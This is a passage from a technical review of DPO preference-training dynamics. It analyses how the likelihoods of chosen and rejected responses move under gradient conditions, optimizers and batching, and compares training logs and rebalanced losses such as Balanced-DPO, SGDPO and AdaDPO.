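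One version of the account holds up, because g_w is short when the model is already nearly certain of every token in the chosen response. At a probability of 0.99 per token, the logit gradients are about 70 times shorter than at 0.3, and even a small overlap with the rejected response could outweigh them. But g_w is short because the chosen tokens are nearly certain, not because the rejected probability is low. It also lengthens as soon as the chosen response starts to lose probability, which limits how far this mechanism alone can lower that probability.

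### Other losses and other responses

The equations also cover losses that give the two log-probabilities unequal weights. Write d_w for the weight on the chosen gradient and d_l for the weight on the rejected one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, treat training as continuous and obtain these rates of change:

- chosen log-probability: d_w |g_w|² − d_l g_w·g_l
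- rejected log-probability: d_w g_w·g_l − d_l |g_l|²

In the equation for the chosen response, Chen, Wu and colleagues call the first term self-reinforcement and the second coupling drag. In DPO, d_w and d_l both equal βσ(−m), so the general equations reduce to the earlier ones. Yuan and colleagues had already derived the same general form for discrete steps, but only for losses based on a margin. Chen, Wu and colleagues extend it to losses that score the two responses separately.

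One such loss, DIL-BCE, weights the chosen gradient by σ(−chosen log-ratio) and the rejected gradient by σ(rejected log-ratio). For the earlier pair with log-ratios of −2 and −10, these weights are 0.88 and 0.000045, so the drag has almost disappeared. DPO with β = 0.1 gives both gradients the same factor of 0.31, before multiplying by β, so its weighting does not reduce the drag relative to the push on the chosen response.

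With unequal weights, the margin is no longer guaranteed to grow. If g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the chosen log-probability changes by d_w − 2d_l and the rejected one by 2d_w − 5d_l. When d_w is between 2 and 2.5 times d_l, the chosen log-probability rises and the rejected one falls. Above 2.5 times, both rise, and above 3 times, the rejected one rises faster, so the margin shrinks.

Yuan and colleagues compared nine losses on TL;DR. Four of them (CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC) add a term that rewards a higher chosen log-probability, which increases d_w and leaves d_l unchanged. The chosen log-probability rose consistently under all four. This agrees with the equations but is weak evidence for them, because almost any theory would predict that rewarding the chosen response makes it more likely.

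The same reasoning applies to a response y that is in neither half of the pair. In units of ηβσ(−m), its log-probability changes by

g_y·g_w − g_y·g_l,

where g_y is its own gradient. It gains if it has more in common with the chosen response than with the rejected one, as measured by these dot products.

Jian and colleagues tracked a response outside the training pairs in an experiment with the single prompt "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 answers from Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, then trained the model with DPO on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out its most likely answer. The correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but the omitted answer also gained probability. Jian and colleagues argue that lost probability tends to move to whatever the model already favored. Ren and Sutherland describe a similar mechanism, the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated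 DPO* summarizes it as probability concentrating on high-confidence outputs while both responses in the pair become less likely.

### Other pairs and other optimizers

The condition describes a small step of plain gradient descent on one pair, and real training differs in several ways. Developers average the gradient over a batch of pairs. For a batch of N pairs, numbered by k, the chosen log-probability of pair i changes by

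(ηβ/N) Σ_k σ(−m_k) g_w,i · (g_w,k − g_l,k).

Only one of the N terms comes from the pair itself. Yuan and colleagues used batches of 16 for TL;DR, so 15 terms came from other pairs. Their plots show held-out pairs, so all the movement in those plots comes from training on other pairs. The condition can explain that movement only if training pairs and held-out pairs have similar gradients, which is plausible when all of them are summaries of the same kind. The margin is also no longer guaranteed to grow, because a step on one pair can narrow the margin of another.

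Such influences are probably strong in the sentiment experiment, where the same few sentences recur throughout the dataset. "Positive sentiment" is the chosen response for a happy tweet and the rejected response for a sad one. Updates from different pairs therefore push the same tokens in opposite directions, and the net change in a chosen response's likelihood can differ in sign from its own |g_w|² − g_w·g_l.

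The choice of optimizer can also determine whether the chosen log-probability rises or falls. Adam rescales each entry of the update separately, which can change the update's direction. On the first step, it reduces each entry to little more than its sign. Suppose the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities are g_w = (1, 2) and g_l = (4, 1). Plain gradient descent moves the weights along g_w − g_l = (−3, 1), which changes the chosen log-probability by −1 and the rejected one by −11. Adam's first step goes along (−1, 1), which changes them by +1 and −3, so the chosen log-probability rises even though the gradients satisfy the condition for it to fall.

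The DPO runs in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, for instance, use AdamW, a variant of Adam, with batches of 256 pairs. A version of the condition for Adam would weight every entry in each dot product by Adam's current scaling factor. It would also have to account for momentum, which lets earlier batches influence the current update.

Even for plain gradient descent, the equations are only approximate when steps are large, and both gradients change during training. A condition that holds at step 100 may fail at step 1,000, as in the run by Jian and colleagues. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore use their equations to find the sign of each change and don't claim to predict exact trajectories.

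Correctly predicting the likelihoods would also not be enough to predict the trained model's quality. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* compared rejected responses from the model being trained with those from smaller models, and the smaller models' responses led to better results. The likelihood curves during training did not consistently indicate which source would work better.

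## What do measurements during training show?

In published training logs, the rejected log-probability usually moves further than the chosen one, mostly by a factor of between one and six. The difference would be far larger if the gradient ratio determined how fast each log-probability moves. At a margin of 0.8 with β = 0.1, the probability-space gradient is about 3,000 times larger for the rejected response than for the chosen one.

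### A network with ten responses

Yan and colleagues built a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses to illustrate the 3D-properties. Responses 1 to 4 are the best answers to prompts 1 to 4, responses 5 to 8 serve as rejected responses, and the last two appear in no pair. A three-layer network takes a prompt as input and returns a probability for each response. Before DPO, they trained the network to give each of the first eight responses a probability of 0.12, which leaves 0.04 for the two unseen ones together.

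Over 500 epochs of DPO, the average probability of the chosen responses rose at first and later fell, while the probabilities of the rejected responses dropped toward zero. Once the average chosen probability began to fall, unseen responses gained the probability that the chosen and rejected responses lost.

With so few responses, the rejected log-probability would fall faster than the chosen one rises, even in the single-softmax model. Once the chosen response has reached a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one is close to zero, a step raises the chosen log-probability by 0.4δ and lowers the rejected one by 1.6δ.

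The later fall of the chosen probability depends on the weights that the prompts share, since training would only have raised it if each prompt had separate logits. Each prompt has its own input weights, but all four share the later layers. Suppose a step on prompt 2 raises the logit of response 2 by δ and lowers that of response 5 by δ. Prompt 1 uses the same output weights, so response 2 gains probability there too, and some of that probability comes from prompt 1's own best answer. If the hidden states of the two prompts overlap by a share k, the output layer changes the log-probability of that answer by −kδ(p_2 − p_5), where p_2 and p_5 are the probabilities at prompt 1. The change is zero while all eight responses have probability 0.12. Once the probability of response 5 is close to zero, the answer's log-probability falls by about 0.12kδ, and steps on any of the three other prompts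 can cause such losses. The output layer lowers the log-probability of the unseen responses by the same amount, so this effect doesn't explain why they gained. Changes in the hidden layers, which shift all ten logits at once, could explain that gain.

Yan and colleagues also varied the starting probabilities, using 0.12 to imitate on-policy responses and 0.02 to imitate off-policy ones. When everything started at 0.12, the best response rose to a peak of about 0.6, and little probability moved to the unseen responses. The researchers infer that a rejected response with a higher starting probability takes longer to collapse. But the difference between 0.02 and 0.12 is only 1.8 nats, and with β = 0.1 the gap must reach 11 nats before the gradient weight halves. The comparison is also confounded, because if all eight listed responses start at 0.02, the two unseen ones hold 84% of the probability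 before DPO begins.

Yan and colleagues say the toy model amplifies the effects. It trains on the same few pairs hundreds of times, whereas DPO on a language model typically makes one pass through the data.

### Eight runs on mathematics problems

Their experiments on real models used Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, which work in Chinese and English, and problems from MATH, a standard dataset of competition mathematics. For the on-policy data, a Baichuan model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. For the off-policy data, the chosen response was the dataset's own solution, and the rejected one came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model. Mixing these sources gives four settings. Each run made one pass through the data with β = 0.1. The 5,826 on-policy pairs, in batches of 80, give at most 73 updates.

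The table shows the change in average log-probability per token, calculated from the values before and after training. The last two columns show the share of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks on held-out MATH problems and on SuperCLUE-Math, a second test set.

| Model | Chosen from | Rejected from | Chosen change | Rejected change | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | before DPO | before DPO | – | – | 6.0% | 46.3% |
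| 13B | Baichuan | Baichuan | −0.050 | −0.059 | 7.9% | 52.8% |
| 13B | dataset | Baichuan | +0.051 | −0.306 | 4.8% | 47.9% |
| 13B | Baichuan | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| 13B | dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 3.2% | 39.5% |
| 33B | before DPO | before DPO | – | – | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| 33B | Baichuan | Baichuan | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| 33B | dataset | Baichuan | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2% | 72.2% |
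| 33B | Baichuan | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| 33B | dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6% | 80.2% |

The rejected log-probability moved further than the chosen one in seven of the eight runs. This suggests a real tendency, but the runs aren't eight independent tests because both models trained on the same pairs. The exception is the 33B model trained on dataset solutions against its own samples, where the chosen log-probability moved more than twice as far as the rejected one.

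The off-policy text is the chosen response in one mixed setting and the rejected response in the other. In the 33B model, the off-policy text moved further in both settings, whether it was chosen or rejected, as one would expect if surprising tokens move faster. In the 13B model, the rejected response moved further in both settings, whether or not it was off-policy.

These settings also test the two versions of the gradient ratio. The 13B model gave the chosen dataset solutions a log-probability of −1.68 per token and the rejected Baichuan samples −0.92, and the chosen solutions were still less likely after training. If both responses had 200 tokens, the raw-probability gradient was at least e^79 times as large for the chosen response before and after training, but the rejected response moved six times as far. The ratio by Feng and colleagues divides each probability by its reference value,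 so it predicts that the rejected response will move more whenever the margin is positive. The prediction was correct in this run and wrong in the corresponding 33B run.

The chosen likelihood fell only when both responses were Baichuan samples, which is also the setting with the best average accuracy for both models. This fits poorly with the third of the 3D-properties, a joint fall of both likelihoods, which should be mildest with on-policy data. Yan and colleagues point instead to the rejected likelihood, which fell least in this setting. The lead in accuracy is clear for the 13B model and thin for the 33B model, whose four MATH scores lie within two standard errors of each other. (The published averages for the 13B model weight each test set by the size of the other one. With the correct weights, the on-policy run scores 23.6% instead of 37.1%, but it still comes first.)

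In the 33B on-policy run, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grew by only 0.001 nats per token. For a 200-token solution, that is a margin of about 0.02, so the loss had hardly fallen. Yet the share of full marks on MATH rose by about four points. Average log-probabilities on the training responses can evidently leave out much of what changes in a model.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* uses an identity that helps explain why on-policy runs move so little. Because probabilities sum to one, the gradient of log π(y|x) averages exactly zero over responses sampled from the model itself. Pushing down random samples therefore produces updates with no common direction, and they largely cancel across pairs. When GPT-4 selects the best and worst samples, the updates share some direction, but less than they would with text from another model. Qwen's responses all share certain patterns,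 so every pair pushes against those patterns.

Only the 33B runs are properly on-policy, because Yan and colleagues reused the 33B model's samples for the 13B model, which wrote too few good solutions of its own. Before training, the 33B model gives the chosen samples a log-probability of −0.36 per token, and the 13B model gives them −0.92. Yan and colleagues cite the log-probabilities before training as confirmation that the two models' outputs have practically the same distribution, but models with the same distribution would assign the same log-probability to a given text.

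### What the gradient plot adds

Yan and colleagues also plot the two probability-space gradients during on-policy training on MATH. The rejected gradient grows while the chosen one stays almost constant, which they present as support for their first property. This is weak evidence, because the ratio of the rejected gradient to the chosen one is p_w/p_l by definition. Any method that widened the gap between the two log-probabilities would raise this ratio, whatever caused the widening.

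Suppose both responses start at a log-probability of −50, with β = 0.1, and we measure the gradient of the loss with respect to each response's probability. If the rejected log-probability falls by 4 nats and the chosen one stays the same, the rejected gradient becomes 44 times larger and the chosen gradient shrinks by 20%. If the chosen log-probability rises by 4 nats instead, the rejected gradient shrinks by 20% and the chosen gradient becomes 68 times smaller. The ratio of the rejected gradient to the chosen one grows 55-fold in both cases, even though the rejected probability barely falls in the second. The individual gradient curves differ between the two cases, but a plot of the log-probabilities shows directly which response changed.

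The plot also doesn't represent typical pairs well. In the on-policy runs, the average chosen and rejected log-probabilities fell by similar amounts, so the two gradients of a typical pair should have grown by similar factors. A few very unlikely responses probably shaped the curves, because the factor 1/p is largest for them.

### Recent logs

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, dated October 1, 2026, contains one of the most detailed recent training logs. The student model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first learned to imitate programs written by GPT-4o. It then went through one epoch of DPO, about 95 updates, with other GPT-4o programs as the chosen responses. Only the source of the rejected programs differed between runs. The researchers measured the log-probabilities of whole responses on a fixed set of 512 prompts, so changes in the log come from the model, not the text.

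| Source of rejected programs | Log-probability per token before DPO | Length of average gradient | Chosen change | Rejected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student itself | −0.09 | 1.56 | −6.8 | −16.3 |
| Original Qwen2.5-14B | −0.23 | 2.28 | −8.2 | −44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.29 | 2.83 | −10.2 | −63.5 |

In these three runs, the rejected response became less likely for every prompt, and the chosen response also became less likely for 87% to 95% of prompts. The rejected log-probability fell 2.4 to 6.2 times as far as the chosen log-probability.

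The third column gives the length of the average gradient of the rejected log-probability, measured on the output layer before DPO began. It ranks the three sources in the same order as the later falls. Every margin was then zero, so the ratio x2/x1 was 1 for all pairs and could not distinguish the sources. Raw probabilities give the correct order, because less likely responses have larger gradients. But using average likelihood and program length, they imply a gradient for the 3B model's programs about e^64 times that for the student's own, while the actual falls differ by a factor of four. Three sources are too few to show whether likelihood, length or something else about the programs matters most.

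The chosen likelihood fell here even though the chosen programs came from another model. It rose in every Baichuan run with dataset solutions. One possible reason is that the Qwen student had just learned to imitate GPT-4o, so the chosen programs contained few surprising tokens. That would make g_w short, and a small overlap with g_l would then be enough to lower the programs' likelihood. The dataset solutions were far less familiar to the Baichuan models.

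Across the sources, the average change in the chosen log-probability had a correlation of only 0.02 with the improvement on held-out programming problems.

Much longer training gives similar proportions. Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium for 1,000 epochs on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. The average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for chosen responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for rejected responses, a drop about 2.9 times as large.

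*ACPO* (2026) tracks β times each log-ratio in a model that handles both images and text. Under DPO, the chosen value rose briefly and then declined, ending near +2, while the rejected value ended near −25. *ACPO* treats the decline as likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely during preference training even though the margin grows. But a value of +2 means that the chosen responses were still more likely, on average, than under the reference model. Reports of displacement may therefore refer to a fall from a peak or a fall below the starting point, and only the second leaves the model less likely to produce the chosen answer than it was before DPO. The final margin of 27 gives a gradient weight of about 2 in 10^12. A typical pair had practically stopped contributing by then, so harder pairs must have driven any remaining movement.

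### Which response matters more for the result?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than the quality of the rejected ones, which suggests that DPO does not mainly teach models what to avoid. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. They collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a separate reward model. They then varied either the chosen or the rejected response while holding the other fixed, and measured performance on several benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference system.

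On UltraFeedback prompts, with the worst response kept as the rejected one, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval score, corrected for answer length, from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best response was kept as the chosen one and the rejected one varied, scores stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, scores ranged from 15.2 to 20.9 when the chosen response varied and from 19.2 to 20.9 when the rejected one did.

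Another comparison tested the quality of the chosen responses separately from the gap in reward scores between chosen and rejected responses. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was nearly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

The rejected response still had some influence. Pan, Cai and colleagues report no consistent trend when they varied it, but on UltraFeedback, scores on AlpacaEval, MMLU (general knowledge) and IFEval (following instructions) all rose at each step as the rejected response got worse. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, with the chosen programs fixed, changing the source of the rejected ones raised the 14B student's success rate from 58.2% to 62.6%. Further supervised training on the chosen programs alone gave 60.9%, so whether DPO did better than that depended on the rejected programs.

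Pan, Cai and colleagues also derive a case in which the rejected half of the gradient almost disappears. They keep the chosen responses fixed and sample each rejected response from the current version of the model. For small β, the gradient weight stays near 1/2, so the average parameter gradient is roughly

−(β/2) (average of g_w − average of g_l).

The average of g_l over the model's own samples is zero, by the identity above. This leaves supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. The experimental results fit this fairly well. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

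These results don't contradict the derivatives. The probability-space gradient describes how the loss changes with one probability, while these experiments measure how benchmark scores change with the training data. A rejected log-probability can fall six times as far as the chosen one moves, even if the model's answers depend mostly on which chosen responses it was trained on. The results do contradict Feng and colleagues' conclusion from the gradient ratio that DPO does little to teach a model what a good response is. They also cast doubt on Zhu and colleagues' claim that most of the value of preference training comes from the rejected responses. But they can't show which likelihood moved faster, because Pan, Cai and colleagues report benchmark scores and no log-probabilities.

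### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Chen and colleagues distinguish displacement, which concerns the absolute level of the two probabilities, from gradient imbalance, which concerns how fast they change relative to each other. Logging the chosen and rejected log-probabilities on a fixed set of pairs captures both. The log should include sums over whole responses as well as averages per token, because the two measures can rank the responses differently when their lengths differ. Several causes could produce the same curves, so the log alone can't identify why the probabilities changed.

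A simple experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same pairs, with the chosen and rejected labels swapped for the second copy. If the rejected role causes the faster movement, a different text should move faster in each run. If surprising tokens or length cause it, the same text should move faster in both. The mixed Baichuan settings are close to this design, but they use different texts on the off-policy side, and the results differed between the two models.

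A researcher could also test how well the parameter gradients predict changes in the log-probabilities, by recording |g_w|², |g_l|² and g_w·g_l at regular checkpoints, predicting the next change in each log-probability, and comparing it with the actual change. Jian and colleagues tracked such quantities for one model with 0.5 billion parameters. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* reports gradients only for the start of training, and no dot products between the gradients of chosen and rejected responses. Repeating the comparison with Adam's scaling factors and the other pairs in the batch included would show how much of the change in log-probabilities the one-pair condition does not account for.

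A response's total log probability falls by the same amount whether ten tokens each lose 1 nat or a hundred each lose 0.1, but logs for individual tokens could show where the fall occurs. According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), tokens with low likelihood dominate the gradient, and displacement is concentrated in a few outlier tokens. For responses that differ in one token, the theorem by Yuan and colleagues instead predicts a fall at every shared token after the difference.

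## What happens when the two gradients are rebalanced?

Several research groups have changed the DPO loss to favor the chosen response, and most of the resulting models score better than models trained with ordinary DPO. These changes also add supervised training on the chosen response, and some of them alter β or the size of the updates, so the gains don't show that the larger probability-space gradient on the rejected response was limiting DPO's performance.

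The added supervised training is visible in the update itself. Let d_w be the weight that a loss puts on g_w, and d_l the weight it puts on g_l. One step then moves the model along

d_w g_w − d_l g_l = d_l (g_w − g_l) + (d_w − d_l) g_w.

The first term on the right is an ordinary DPO step, and the second is a supervised fine-tuning step on the chosen response. Any loss with d_w greater than d_l therefore combines the two. By the inner-product condition, the second term also makes the chosen response's probability more likely to rise.

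If unequal probability-space gradients cause DPO's weaknesses, a loss should work better the closer its d_w/d_l is to p_w/p_l, the ratio that makes the two gradients equal. In the earlier pair, the log-probability fell from −50 to −52 for the chosen response and from −50 to −60 for the rejected one, so equal gradients would require d_w to be e^8, or about 2,981, times d_l.

### Separate weights for the two responses

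Yan and colleagues made the simplest change. Their Flex-DPO gives each log-ratio its own constant:

L = −log σ(β_w log x1 − β_l log x2).

In a poem-writing task, quality peaked with β_l near 0.08. With β_w at the common value of 0.1, d_w is then only 1.25 times d_l. Lowering β_l further made the poems worse, even though it would bring the gradients closer to balance for pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

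Ma and colleagues let the weight vary from pair to pair. Their "naive" balanced loss has the same value as the DPO loss, but it multiplies the chosen half of the gradient by

λ = 1 + log(p_w/p_l), with the logarithm clipped to a narrow range.

Exact balance requires λ to be roughly p_w/p_l, but the method uses the logarithm of this ratio because the full ratio would make training unstable. In one language model experiment, the clipping limit was 0.3. With that limit, the asymmetric version of the loss keeps λ between 1 and 1.3, so it never weakens the push on the chosen response. The symmetric version also allows values down to 1/1.3 (about 0.77) when the chosen response is the less likely one. The log probabilities of whole responses usually differ by several nats, so λ is nearly always at one end of its range.

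The symmetric version is the better test of the theory. When the chosen response is less likely than the rejected one, its probability-space gradient is already larger, so balance requires a smaller chosen weight. Ma and colleagues compared the versions on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and safety, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. A reward model scored the answers for helpfulness, and a cost model scored them for harm, where lower is better.

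| Loss | Helpfulness | Harm | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.69 | −1.94 | 68.2% |
| Naive, asymmetric | −0.21 | −2.55 | 77.7% |
| Naive, symmetric | −0.81 | −1.82 | 67.6% |
| Balanced-DPO | 0.78 | −4.13 | 86.2% |

The asymmetric version improved on DPO by 9.5 points, while the symmetric version did slightly worse than DPO on all three measures. Ma and colleagues attribute the symmetric version's results to instability, because its validation loss sometimes jumped during training.

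The inner-product condition suggests why a smaller chosen weight could hurt. Suppose g_w and g_l have the same length and a cosine of 0.85, a typical value in Yuan and colleagues' plots. With equal weights, the chosen log-probability changes by +0.15 in units of d_l|g_w|². With λ = 1.3 the change is +0.45, and with λ = 0.77 it is −0.08. The symmetric version would therefore lower the chosen likelihood on the pairs where the model already considers the chosen response less likely.

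The ranking was different in a toy problem with 20 prompts and 20 possible responses, where the symmetric version earned the highest reward (5.40, against 4.56 for the asymmetric version and 4.28 for DPO). With so few possible responses, probability-space gradients better indicate how fast the probabilities change, so balancing them may well help. The experiment is little evidence that the same would hold for answers of a paragraph or more.

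### Balanced-DPO and a smaller β

The safety rate of 86.2% belongs to the method that Ma and colleagues recommend, Balanced-DPO. It multiplies the chosen log-ratio by λ_w and the rejected one by 1 − λ_w, where

λ_w = log p_l / (log p_w + log p_l).

If the two responses are equally likely, Balanced-DPO gives both a weight of 0.5, whereas DPO gives both a weight of 1, so at the start of training Balanced-DPO is exactly DPO with half the β. Unequal log-probabilities make the weights only slightly unequal. When the log-probabilities are −50 for the chosen response and −60 for the rejected one, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, a ratio of 1.2, whereas exact balance would require a ratio of 22,000.

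Balanced-DPO can also put more weight on lowering the rejected response's probability than on raising the chosen one's. For example, if the chosen response is longer and has a log-probability of −80, while the rejected one has −50, the weights are 0.38 for the chosen response and 0.62 for the rejected one.

Halving β could account for much of the improvement by itself, since a smaller β lets the model move further from its reference before the updates fade. The comparison on SafeRLHF includes no DPO run with half the β, so we can't tell how much the tilt contributed. The gain was smaller on Anthropic's HH dataset, where the safety rate rose from 78.3% to 81.9% and the helpfulness score from 1.38 to 1.45.

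The asymmetric naive loss avoids this problem because it leaves β alone. Ma and colleagues also tested a second version that multiplies the chosen log-ratio by λ, which changes the margin and therefore the gradient weight. Its safety rate was 77.5%, compared with 77.7% for the first version. The change in the margin therefore seems to have mattered little on SafeRLHF, and the gain probably came from the stronger push on the chosen response. However, these experiments measured only the scores of finished models, so they don't show whether the chosen likelihood rose.

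### SGDPO's guiding term

Zhu and colleagues wanted to keep the chosen gradient from shrinking as the rejected probability falls. Their loss, SGDPO, compares each response with a random sample of the other response's tokens:

L = −½ [ log σ(β log x1 − β log Y2) + log σ(β log Y1 − β log x2) ].

Here Y1 and Y2 are the probability ratios between the current and reference models for the sampled chosen and rejected tokens. The sample size is a fraction r of the shorter response's length in tokens.

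Suppose both responses have 40 tokens, r is 0.6, and the log-ratios are again −2 and −10. The samples then have log-ratios of about −1.2 and −6. The derivation by Zhu and colleagues treats the sampled terms as constants. Under that assumption, with β = 0.1, the gradient weight is σ(−0.4) = 0.40 for the chosen response and σ(−0.88) = 0.29 for the rejected one, a ratio of 1.37. The ratio falls to 1.09 at r = 0.9 and to 1 at r = 1, where each sample contains the whole response.

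On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that a judge model scores from 1 to 10, SGDPO beat DPO with all four starting models:

| Starting model | DPO | SGDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 7.82 | 8.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 6.85 | 7.44 |
| Qwen 2 7B, instruct | 8.21 | 8.36 |
| Qwen 2 7B, base | 7.43 | 7.67 |

On the two Llama models, DPO had made the scores worse than before preference training, so it was a weak baseline for SGDPO there. Zhu and colleagues also selected the best-scoring value of r, which gave SGDPO an advantage because DPO has no such setting.

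The most informative experiment, which varied r, suggests that shifting weight toward the chosen response doesn't fully explain the gain. On the Llama base model, scores tended to be higher at lower r, which shifts more weight, but the best score, 7.44, came at r = 0.9, where the shift is small. At r = 1, SGDPO still scored 3.06% higher than DPO, more than a third of its largest gain in this series.

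Even at r = 1, SGDPO differs from DPO when the responses differ in length, because it samples only as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains. SGDPO therefore partly corrects for length. SamPO, a method designed to reduce length bias, scored 7.11 on the same model, close to the 7.06 implied by SGDPO's 3.06% gain.

Zhu and colleagues tracked the chosen and rejected log-ratios. The curves differed greatly between models under DPO and were more consistent under SGDPO. With DPO, the chosen likelihood fell on Qwen 2 instruct. At the end of training on the Llama base model, both log-ratios were lower at r = 0.9 than at r = 0.6, so the likelihoods moved in the predicted direction more reliably than the scores did.

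### AdaDPO's clipped ratio

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing exact balance. Their loss, AdaDPO, replaces the β of the chosen log-ratio with

β_w = β · x1/x2,

and leaves the β of the rejected log-ratio unchanged. The ratio x1/x2 counts as a constant when the optimizer computes gradients, so the two gradients with respect to x1 and x2 are equal for every pair.

Training on long responses was unstable when x1/x2 was computed over whole responses, so Chen and colleagues used a milder formula in their experiments. They averaged the log-ratios per token and capped the result at 2. For the 40-token pair, the averages are −0.05 and −0.25, so the factor is e^0.2, or 1.22, instead of 2,981. At the first training step, the factor is 1 for every pair, so AdaDPO is identical to DPO.

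Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback with each loss, using every combination of four learning rates and four values of β, for 16 runs per loss. The table shows the best run for each loss.

| Benchmark | DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Arena-Hard | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| MT-Bench | 8.01 | 8.03 |

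AdaDPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 is about as large as the reported standard error of 1.8 points, and the confidence intervals on Arena-Hard overlap. The full grid is better evidence, because AdaDPO had the higher length-corrected score in 13 of the 16 settings. That would happen by chance about 1% of the time if the settings were independent, but they aren't fully independent because they share one starting model, one dataset and one set of test questions. Without the length correction, AdaDPO led in only 9 settings.

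AdaDPO's gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is small, but an ordinary change in learning rate or β probably doesn't explain it. A larger chosen weight makes the updates larger, which could have the same effect as raising DPO's learning rate. But the grid included learning rates from 3 × 10^−7 to 10^−6 and β from 0.005 to 0.1, and the best DPO run still scored slightly lower than AdaDPO.

Whether balance explains it is another matter. Chen and colleagues raised the cap on the factor at β = 0.01, which allows the loss to come closer to equal gradients:

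| Cap on the factor | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43.7% |
| 2 | 44.2% |
| 2.5 | 40.5% |
| 5 | 38.4% |
| 10 | 34.9% |

Results got much worse when the cap was raised above 2. Chen and colleagues attribute this to instability from very large weights. That explanation is plausible, but if it's right, the experiment can't show any benefit of moving closer to balance. They also describe performance as robust for caps between 1.5 and 2.5, although scores in that range differ by 3.7 points, nearly twice AdaDPO's lead over DPO.

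Another check replaced x1/x2 with p_w/p_l, which balances the gradients in raw probabilities. The AlpacaEval scores were essentially the same, although the two ratios can differ considerably in which pairs they correct. For example, if the average per-token probability before training is e^−1 for the chosen response and e^−1.5 for the rejected one, x1/x2 is 1 and p_w/p_l is 1.65. Since both definitions of balance worked about equally well, the benefit may come from something they share, such as a chosen weight that is often somewhat above 1.

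Models trained with AdaDPO also gave shorter answers than those trained with DPO in 12 of 16 settings. Chen and colleagues see this as direct evidence that gradient asymmetry makes models exploit the judge's preference for length. But AdaDPO's factor uses per-token averages, a form of length normalization that DPO lacks and that could affect answer length by itself.

The AdaDPO paper reports the margin and how often the loss ranked the chosen response higher, but it doesn't report the chosen likelihood and leaves displacement to future work. The ranking measure is also harder to compare between DPO and AdaDPO than the paper suggests. The paper calls it scale-invariant, but AdaDPO scales only the chosen reward, which can change the ranking. For example, if the log-ratios are −6 for the chosen response and −10 for the rejected one, the pair is ranked correctly under DPO's definition. If AdaDPO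 scales the chosen log-ratio by 2, it becomes −12 and the ranking reverses.

### How much imbalance the weights remove

These losses leave most of the gradient imbalance in place. The next table applies each one to the earlier 40-token pair, with log-probabilities of −52 and −60. The last column gives the rejected probability-space gradient divided by the chosen one. The calculations treat all adaptive weights as constants.

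| Loss | d_w ÷ d_l | Remaining gradient ratio |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 2,981 |
| Balanced-DPO | 1.15 | 2,584 |
| AdaDPO | 1.22 | 2,441 |
| Flex-DPO, β_l = 0.08 | 1.25 | 2,385 |
| Naive balanced loss | 1.30 | 2,293 |
| SGDPO, r = 0.6 | 1.37 | 2,178 |

If a 3,000-fold imbalance were the cause of DPO's problems, reducing it to a little over 2,000-fold should hardly help. A modest change in weights can matter a great deal for the inner-product condition, though. Suppose the cosine between g_w and g_l is 0.85 and g_l is 1.3 times as long as g_w. In units of d_l|g_w|², the chosen log-probability then changes by

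d_w/d_l − 0.85 × 1.3 = d_w/d_l − 1.105.

Under DPO the result is about −0.11, so the chosen likelihood falls. Even the smallest correction in the table, 1.15, makes the result positive. Weights of this size could plausibly stop the chosen likelihood from falling because they outweigh the overlap between the two responses' gradients, but they barely change the imbalance that most of these methods are meant to correct.

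### Bounded-DPO

Another group of losses limits the push on the rejected response. Cho and colleagues do this in Bounded-DPO by replacing the rejected probability p_l in the loss with a mixture:

λ p_l + (1 − λ) q_l.

Because the reference probability q_l is fixed, the mixture can't approach zero. With the preferred value of λ = 0.5, even a rejected probability of zero adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the gap between the log-ratios. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the probability of the chosen response.

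Cho and colleagues justify the mixture by pointing to the factor 1/p_l in DPO's probability-space gradient, which they expect to cause unbounded updates. That factor cancels in the parameter gradient, but the mixture also changes the log-probability gradient, and this change is real. The rejected weight becomes

d_l = d_w · λx2 / (λx2 + 1 − λ).

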